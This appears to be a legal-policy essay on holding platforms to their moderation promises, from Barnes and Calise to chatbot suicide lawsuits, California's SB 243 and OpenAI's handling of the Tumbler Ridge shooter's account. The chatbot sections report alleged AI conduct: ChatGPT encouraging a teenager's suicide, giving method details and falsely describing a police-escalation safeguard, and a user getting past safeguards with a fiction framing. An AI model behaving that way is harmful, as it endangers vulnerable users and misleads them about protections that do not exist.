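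Barnes's claim survived another motion to dismiss in December 2009, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Barnes v. Yahoo Opinion on Remand* (2009). The firm cautioned website operators not to let employees make promises the company could not keep.

### Promises to all users

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to statements that companies had made to all their users. The plaintiffs in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* had bought goods through fraudulent advertisements on Facebook. Christopher Calise paid for a car engine kit that never arrived, and Anastasia Groschen received a toy that looked nothing like the one advertised. They alleged that Meta courted scam advertisers and told employees to ignore violations because the advertisements brought in billions of dollars.

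In its terms of service at the time, Meta promised that if it learned of harmful content or conduct, "we will take appropriate action", such as removing content or disabling an account. Meta also stated in its Community Standards that it removed content that deliberately deceived or defrauded people. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a contract claim based on these statements, but did bar the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, which did not depend on any promise. The court left it to the trial judge to decide whether the terms created an enforceable contract.

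The Ninth Circuit decided *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc.* (2024) two months later. Yolo was an anonymous messaging app, marketed mainly to teenagers, that reached ten million users with a staff of no more than ten. It told new users that it would ban them for inappropriate use and would reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. The plaintiffs alleged that it never did either. They included the estate of Carson Bride, a teenager who had tried to find out who was sending him humiliating messages and who died by suicide in 2020.

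The court allowed claims that Yolo had misrepresented what it would do, but not claims that an anonymous app for teenagers was a defective product. It wrote that Section 230 does not immunise companies "from breaking their promises". It also said that its decision did not make every breach of a platform's own terms grounds for a lawsuit.

The plaintiffs got past Section 230 but still lost. Yolo stopped defending the case, yet the trial court twice refused to enter judgment against it and dismissed the suit in May 2026. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) quotes the court's reasons at length in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*. Yolo had addressed its warnings to bullies ("you will be banned"), so the judge did not think victims could treat them as promises made to them. The judge also found terms such as "inappropriate usage" and "harassing messages" too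 subjective to enforce. Goldman, who supports a broad reading of Section 230, thinks the appeal court only gave the families false hope.

*Calise* has gone better for the plaintiffs. In September 2025 the trial judge found that Meta had made "unambiguous and well-defined promises" and had plausibly broken them. Meta's terms capped the damages that users could claim, but the judge refused to apply the cap, reasoning that it would let Meta avoid responsibility for fraud it knew about. The disclaimer that the court in *Barnes* described as an easy way out may therefore not always work. The judge allowed Meta to appeal before trial. As of August 2026, the appeal was pending and nobody had won damages.

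### What makes a moderation promise definite enough

"Appropriate action" is not obviously a clear promise. Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, suggests that Meta may only have been listing what it reserved the right to do, and asks who decides what is appropriate. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the promise, though vague, is clear enough to rule out doing nothing. Reasonable people can disagree about how a platform should respond to a suspected scam, but telling staff to ignore known scammers, as the plaintiffs allege Meta did, would not be appropriate on any reading.

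In *Lloyd v. Facebook, Inc.*, another judge of the same trial court, the Northern District of California, reached the opposite result about similar Facebook rules. Susan Lloyd alleged that users had been threatening to rape and murder her since 2016, and that Facebook had left the posts up after hundreds of reports. She relied on the company's commitment to making Facebook a safe place and on its statements that it removed threats and harassment. The judge dismissed the contract claim, writing that "a policy is not the same thing as a contractual promise".

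Lloyd did not point to a specific provision that Facebook had breached, whereas the *Calise* plaintiffs cited the clause "If we learn ... we will". The difference is small, since both sets of rules said that Facebook removed a particular kind of content.

Courts have been less willing to enforce broad assurances of safety. In *Doe v. Grindr Inc* (2025), a 15-year-old boy had joined Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, by stating that he was an adult. He alleged that four men he met through the app raped him on consecutive days. One of his claims relied on Grindr's statement that it had designed the app to create a "safe and secure environment". The Ninth Circuit said this statement described Grindr's moderation policy and was too general to enforce. *YouTube Isn’t Liable for User Uploads of Animal Abuse Videos* (Goldman, 2024) describes a case over such videos that failed on similar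 grounds, because the plaintiffs relied on YouTube's general terms and guidelines.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, supported Meta's request to appeal in *Calise*. Its *Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) argued that courts were turning aspirations into promises, which would leave websites to choose between vague policies and endless contract suits. The privacy cases suggest this worry is reasonable. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the appeals court's opinion in *Calise*, was more concerned that broad immunity encourages "willful blindness" when a company makes money from unlawful content, as he argued in a separate concurrence.

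### European laws that hold platforms to their own rules

The European Union and the United Kingdom have made platforms' own rules enforceable by statute. Their regulators do not have to prove that a rule was a contractual promise, or that anyone relied on it.

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to explain in their terms what they restrict and how they moderate. Services must be diligent, objective and proportionate in enforcing those restrictions, with due regard for users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. These duties have applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023 and to online services generally since February 2024. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. Users can complain to the platform, take many disputes to an independent body and seek compensation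 for losses.

Article 14 most clearly helps a user whose post a platform has removed without a proper basis in its rules. A platform that ignores its own ban on harassment may also breach its duty to act diligently, but the victim has to rely on that much less specific duty. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025, concerned misleading "verified" check marks, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it did not test whether a platform breaches Article 14 by failing to enforce its own rules.

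Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 deals more directly with failures to remove content. Since March 2025, services that host users' content have had to explain in their terms of service how they protect people from illegal content, and to apply those terms consistently. A similar duty to protect children has applied since July 2025 to services that children are likely to use. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

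Sections 71 and 72 of the Act also cover lawful content that a platform has chosen to prohibit. A "Category 1" service, broadly one of the largest, must have systems designed to remove any kind of content that it commits to removing in its terms. It generally must not remove posts or ban users for reasons that its terms do not include. These duties were not yet in force at the end of 2025. Ofcom had delayed its register of the services concerned after a legal challenge by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and planned to publish it in July 2026.

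Neither law generally specifies which lawful posts a platform must prohibit, so a platform can reduce what it has to enforce by deleting a rule. The EU limits this option for very large platforms by requiring them to assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors or elections, whatever their terms contain.

### From voluntary EU codes to codes under the Act

The EU has also given legal weight to promises that platforms first made together. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to a code on illegal hate speech that committed them to reviewing most valid reports within 24 hours. A code on disinformation followed in 2018. Its signatories' promises included reducing advertising income for sites that spread disinformation and making political advertising more transparent. A company could leave, as Twitter did with the disinformation code in May 2023.

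The Commission brought a revised hate speech code under the Digital Services Act in January 2025. The companies that signed it promised to review at least two-thirds of reports from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. The disinformation code gained the same status in July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, and breaching a code does not automatically breach the Act. But a very large platform that signs must have independent auditors check whether it keeps its commitments, and the Commission can consider its compliance when judging whether it has done enough about the risks the Act covers.

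Some companies promised less when their promises were about to have legal consequences. In January 2025 Google told the European Commission that it would withdraw from the disinformation code's fact-checking commitments before they gained legal consequences. The public could at least see which commitments Google had dropped.

### New Mexico's deception case against Meta

American states have relied on deception law, which does not require a promise to any particular person. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act and for public nuisance. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) sets out the state's allegation that Meta publicly presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts. To avoid Section 230, the state based its case on Meta's statements and product design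 rather than on users' posts.

In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The total, $375 million, was less than a fifth of what the state had sought.

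Meta's lawyers said the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful content (PBS, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*). Meta also said it would appeal (Fortune, 2026).

The verdict shows how deception law can cover statements that contract law does not. Grindr's assurance of a "safe and secure environment" was too general for a user to enforce as a promise. New Mexico could compare Meta's public assurances with the company's internal warnings and argue that the overall impression was false, without having to show that Meta had promised to do anything specific.

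In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and rejected its Section 230 defence. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for young people's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million. Meta must also make changes under court supervision for five years, including setting time limits for users under 18, ending their overnight notifications, and publishing compliance reports twice a year. Meta earns about $942 million from advertising in a day and a half, so the supervision may matter more to the company than the money.

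### The August 2026 settlement

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026). *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) gives a slightly higher maximum. The states had accused Meta of designing addictive platforms that endangered children. Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026).

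Meta's settlement with 52 attorneys general covers practices that include time limits for teenagers. Meta (2026) described the agreement as building on Teen Accounts, which it launched in 2024 to give teenagers automatic protections and their parents more control. Meta could previously have weakened such protections whenever it liked, but it now has an obligation to the attorneys general to follow the practices in the settlement.

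Meta called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, pointing out that teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. It also has a commercial reason to want this, since a company that must limit teenagers' time on its apps could lose them to competitors without such limits. But the states' case was mainly about addictive design, so the size of the settlement is a poor indicator of how much a company would pay for breaking a moderation promise.

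### Whether enforcement burdens platforms' speech

Platforms object that enforcing moderation promises interferes with their own speech. They argue that deciding which posts to show is an editorial choice, and that a court that second-guesses it acts somewhat like a censor.

The main US ruling is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered all the ways the laws might apply. But a majority also said that selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed like Facebook's is expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects. A state cannot interfere with that activity just to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

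Florida's law also required platforms to apply their moderation standards consistently. This requirement is the closest American counterpart to Article 14. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that it was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside. An American legislature would probably struggle to copy the European approach.

*Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a case about newspapers, is more relevant to platforms' promises to their users than *Moody*, which did not concern such promises. Reporters had promised a political consultant anonymity, but their newspapers named him and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not protect the newspapers from a promissory estoppel claim, partly because they had imposed the restriction on themselves. By the same reasoning, Yahoo would have little basis to complain of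 censorship if a court enforced what its director had told Barnes.

The objection is stronger when a promise depends on a judgement about what users say. The trial judge in the Yolo case imagined that the company had reviewed some of the messages and decided they did not break its rules. A court would then have had to overrule Yolo's view of what counts as bullying to find a breach. Judges tend to find promises of this kind too vague to enforce, so many of the hardest conflicts between contract law and free speech do not arise. The allegations in *Calise* raise less of a problem, because ignoring advertisers that a company knows are frauds is hard to defend as an editorial judgement.

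### How platforms have cut back their rules

Several large platforms have weakened their rules since 2022. Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on Covid misinformation in November of that year, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 US presidential election. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. It also said its automated systems would focus on serious violations, including fraud and scams, and that it would rely more on user reports for the rest.

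Fear of lawsuits does not seem to have been the main cause. Meta said it had been removing too much legitimate speech and making too many mistakes. It made the announcement two weeks before Donald Trump, who had long accused it of censorship, returned to the presidency, and eight months before the trial judge in *Calise* ruled that Meta's promises could bind it.

Legal risk more plausibly explains changes in the wording of the promises themselves. In a later version of its terms, Meta changed a statement that it "will" take appropriate action to say that it "may" do so, based on its own assessment. Under the new wording, Meta can still remove every scam it finds, but a user would have a much weaker contract claim if it did not.

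## Help for suicidal users of chatbots

Crisis referral means directing a user who shows signs of suicide or self-harm to a helpline or other human help. Search engines and social networks began doing this when no law required it, and chatbot companies copied them. California and New York made the practice a legal duty about three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### From search results to chatbots

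In 2010 Google began to show the number of the US suicide prevention helpline above the results when someone searched for ways to end their life. From 2011 Facebook users could report a worrying post, and Facebook would email its author an offer to chat with a counsellor. From 2017 Facebook also used software to look for such posts.

In 2016, Miner and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that only two of the four phone assistants they tested, Apple's Siri and Google Now, offered a helpline when told "I want to commit suicide".

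A search engine can show the same helpline box whatever else is on the page. A chatbot has to detect suicide risk in a conversation that may last for months, and it writes everything the user reads after the helpline number. A company that promises its chatbot will refer users in crisis to a helpline therefore needs to keep a second promise, that the chatbot will not go on to help the user with a suicide plan.

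### What OpenAI and Character.AI promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules it has published since May 2024 on how its models should behave, says that they should not encourage or enable self-harm and should offer crisis resources where appropriate. In a post of August 26, 2025, OpenAI said that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and that ChatGPT directed suicidal users in the United States to the 988 helpline. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes the same post as saying that the company's "top priority" was to make sure that ChatGPT "doesn’t make a hard moment worse".

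Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, banned content that promoted self-harm. In October 2024, as a mother sued the company over her son's death, it announced a pop-up that directed users to a helpline when they typed certain phrases.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. If ChatGPT had responded well to 99% of them, about 12,000 people a week would still have received a poor answer.

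The estimate is rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small differences in how it counts them could change the result a lot. Adding up the weekly figures over a year would also overstate the number of people, because some will appear in many weeks.

### Whether referrals work in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. ChatGPT might correctly offer a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke its own rules.

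Outside testers found similar problems. In 2025, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested four leading chatbots. They reported that the chatbots often responded well to a single explicit statement but did much worse in longer conversations like those teenagers have. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and found, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then supplied detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

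Indirect references to suicide are also a problem. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers to a range of chatbots. According to Florida, the chatbots supported the idea of "crossing into eternity with AI friends" 30% of the time. A pop-up triggered by certain phrases would probably miss such wording.

OpenAI's own tests from October 2025 are more encouraging. In deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. However, OpenAI wrote the tests and defined good behaviour, and results on hard cases do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI has replaced these models several times since, so its results and the critics' may not describe ChatGPT today.

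All of these tests measured what the chatbot wrote, not whether the user got help. The best evidence on that comes from Koko, an online peer support service. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock compared an ordinary referral with one that first asked users what might stop them from calling and then answered those worries. Users who got the longer version were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. Giving users only a phone number therefore seems to help them less than a referral could.

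### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. They also say it offered to help him write a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something out so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to.

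OpenAI's own monitoring is central to the case. Its moderation software scored Adam's messages as he sent them. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, and that the number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. Nobody intervened and the conversations continued. The Raines add that OpenAI automatically blocked conversations when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm.

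The Raines also use the Model Spec against OpenAI. The Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to assume that users had good intentions and not to ask them to clarify what they meant. They argue that ChatGPT could not reliably follow the first rule while it obeyed the second. In an amended complaint of October 2025, they alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules. In 2022 the rules required the model to refuse to discuss suicide. By May 2024, according to the Raines, they barred it from changing the subject or ending the conversation.

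OpenAI could reply that ending the conversation may be the worst thing to do to someone in crisis, and many clinicians would agree. But a rule to keep talking is much harder to defend if the company knew that its safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

The claims in the Raines' *Complaint* include strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn, along with wrongful death and violation of California's unfair competition law. None of the main claims depends on a promise, because the Raines treat OpenAI as a company whose product contributed to the harm and so do not need an undertaking to establish a duty of care. The Model Spec matters instead as evidence of what OpenAI knew and considered safe, and California's courts have been relatively open to such evidence.

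OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that it caused the death and saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had evaded its safeguards, for example by pretending that his questions were for fiction. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid all use for self-harm.

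The hundred referrals help OpenAI show that it kept its promise to refer users to help. They also suggest that the system detected the danger a hundred times and still continued the conversations. The terms of use are a weaker defence, because OpenAI knew that distressed teenagers used ChatGPT, and the safeguards were meant to protect the same suicidal users who break a rule against self-harm.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits, 4 involving suicides*, 2025). In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases, including the Raines', be coordinated so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). At a hearing in July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon grow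 from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge was still planning how to run the litigation, which could take years.

One of the suits involves something like a promise. According to Florida's summary, ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking that it would escalate his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific and imminent plans. He allegedly gave such plans, and nothing happened. OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT had described a safeguard that did not exist.

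This resembles the call in *Barnes*, in which a Yahoo director personally promised to deal with the fake profiles. But courts have not settled whether a chatbot's statement can bind its developer as an employee's can, though in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave about fares. Enneking's family would also need to show that he or somebody else relied on the statement, for instance by not calling for help.

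### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character.AI over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He became deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots, modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide.

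The defendants asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead, including the claims for negligence, product liability and deceptive practices, and made several rulings that matter for later suits:

- Character.AI's app counted as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, though not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.
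- Garcia had alleged enough to support a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm.
- The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech that the First Amendment protects.
- Google had to remain in the case, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it contributed to the technology.

These were preliminary rulings by one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. They do not bind California's courts, but they suggest that a chatbot company may owe its users reasonable care even if it has never promised them anything. That gives companies less reason to avoid making promises for fear of liability. Character.AI's motion did not invoke Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model rather than from another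 user.

No higher court reviewed the decision. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The parties did not disclose the terms, including any payment.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, but it is probably broad enough to cover ChatGPT.

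| What SB 243 requires | What companies already did |
|---|---|
| A protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | OpenAI and Character.AI had rules against such content and referred users to helplines |
| Publication of details of the protocol on the company's website | OpenAI described its approach in the Model Spec and in blog posts |
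| Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, with the number of referrals in the previous year and the protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts | OpenAI had published an estimate of users at risk |
| A notice that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might think it human | Character.AI showed disclaimers in its chats |
| For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Character.AI notified users after an hour, and OpenAI had added break reminders |

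A company without the protocol must not let its chatbot talk to users. This requirement mostly matched what the largest companies already did and made more difference to smaller companion apps, but no company is now free to drop the practice.

The newer reporting duty will give outsiders a regular count of referrals, which no company had promised to publish, and the law requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. But the count is hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a company has many users in distress, that it detects distress well, or that it shows the helpline to many users who are not in distress. The reports do not have to include how often the chatbot went on to give harmful advice, which is the failure the Raines allege.

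SB 243 also lets anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation sue. They can ask the court to order compliance, and can claim legal fees and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They do not have to show that they read the company's policy or relied on it.

It is less clear what counts as a violation. A company might maintain and publish a sensible protocol that its chatbot then breaks in the two-hundredth message of a conversation. The company could argue that the statute requires it to maintain a protocol, which it did. A family could answer that a protocol that regularly fails in long conversations is not one "for preventing" harmful content. The family's reading fits the law's purpose better, but a single failure probably would not be enough to prove a violation.

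### New York's law on AI companions

New York's law took effect earlier, in November 2025. Operators may offer an AI companion only if it has a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Unlike California's break reminder, this requirement also applies to adults.

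Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It does not require companies to publish their protocols or report how often they use them, which will make violations harder for outsiders to spot. It also exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could try to claim this exemption for ChatGPT, although the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its use for emotional support count against that claim.

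### Deception suits by the states

State attorneys general sued chatbot developers before these laws had been tested. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes that suit as a template for other states. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, mainly under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

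Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's claim on its website that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so." The state alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public that ChatGPT was safe, misrepresented how well it tested the product, and failed to warn of its dangers. The state also objects to advertising aimed at parents. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family links its accounts. The penalty for a wilful violation is up to $10,000, twice the maximum that the New Mexico jury imposed on Meta. Florida also wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

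Florida added a negligence claim, alleging that OpenAI's duties of care "were assumed voluntarily, as a condition for the privilege" of selling ChatGPT in the state. Florida uses the language of undertakings but doesn't identify one. It would have a better argument if it relied on the monitoring and referrals that OpenAI carried out.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14. The suits share the same lawyers and many identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Each state relies mainly on its own consumer protection law. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Iowa uses its Consumer Fraud Act and that Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. Montana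 adds claims under its privacy law. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that suing separately let each state use its own law, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

The states' main charge is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix list several things that the states call a façade:

- the company's non-profit status, which it has largely abandoned;
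- a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not fulfil;
- the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app.

The age rating is probably the most useful of these to the states. A parent may well rely on it when deciding whether to let a child use the app, so the states can easily show that it matters to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer divides its computing power. "Built with safety in mind" is even vaguer, and OpenAI can point to real safety work. The states would have to persuade a court that the overall impression was false, as New Mexico did with Meta.

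The deception suits could succeed without proof that OpenAI failed to refer anyone to a helpline, because a company can make every referral it promised and still mislead parents about the rest of the conversation. The states' suits therefore may not settle how well a crisis referral system has to work.

OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are weak evidence about the small minority in danger. In court, OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the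 people harmed were already in crisis.

The states want penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge may hesitate to order that ban under a consumer fraud law. Another 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company.

The legal theory is still untested against a chatbot company. The Iowa Attorney General called the claims novel and said that no court had yet decided such claims in a final judgment. These statements were part of a proposal to hire outside lawyers who would be paid only from any money recovered.

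### How the companies changed their promises

OpenAI and Character.AI promised to do more after the first lawsuits, whereas social media companies have tended to narrow their moderation rules. OpenAI added parental controls, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. According to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, OpenAI also says it estimates users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it is unsure of.

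Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chats for users under 18 from November 24 instead of continuing to promise to make them safe for minors. The Kentucky Attorney General objects that minors could still use other features, including one that generates stories between characters, with some of the stories allegedly explicit.

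## Reporting dangerous users to the police: OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police referral means passing a user's account or conversations to law enforcement because the user may harm others. No American law required OpenAI to refer ChatGPT users. The company created its own review process and threshold for referral, and in June 2025 it decided that the account of a teenager in British Columbia did not meet that threshold. Eight months later she killed eight people. Survivors, bereaved families and the province now argue in court that OpenAI should have called the police.

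### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

OpenAI described how it handles dangerous users in its post of August 26, 2025, which also covered suicidal users. Its systems look for users who are planning to harm others and send their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement".

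Jesse Van Rootselaar's account had gone through a similar process two months earlier. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether Van Rootselaar had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

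The plaintiffs, however, allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. In complaints from September 2026, plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified the decision. They plead Lehane's part "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't claim first-hand knowledge. British Columbia also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

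Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played any part. His statements do not settle whether some investigators wanted to call the police and were overruled.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI says it discovered this only when her name became public after the shooting. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

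### What OpenAI promised afterwards

O’Leary sent the letter on February 26, two days after Canadian ministers had met the company. She made several commitments on OpenAI's behalf:

- to keep strengthening the criteria for police referral, working with the Canadian government and outside experts;
- to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police;
- to direct users in distress to help in their own country or region;
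- to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to review periodically the thresholds its automated systems use.

She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered that account today. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT.

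O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. If that is right, OpenAI relaxed its threshold while it still had time to refer Van Rootselaar, and the plaintiffs can ask why nobody reviewed recent bans. The date also affects what evidence they can use at trial. The federal rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using precautions a company took after an injury to prove negligence, but the rule does not cover changes made before the injury.

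In a letter to the community that spring, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In an April post about its safety policies, OpenAI said that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, "we notify law enforcement". Eight months earlier it had said only that it "may" do so. Meta made the opposite change, from "will" to "may", in its promise to act on harmful content.

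The commitments in O'Leary's letter may not be enforceable. Canada promised nothing in return, so the letter is probably not a contract, and it contains no penalties or deadlines. The April statement may carry more legal risk. If OpenAI regularly failed to notify the police in such cases, a regulator could call the statement deceptive, but would have to show that it was material.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's response

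Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for not notifying the police, and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

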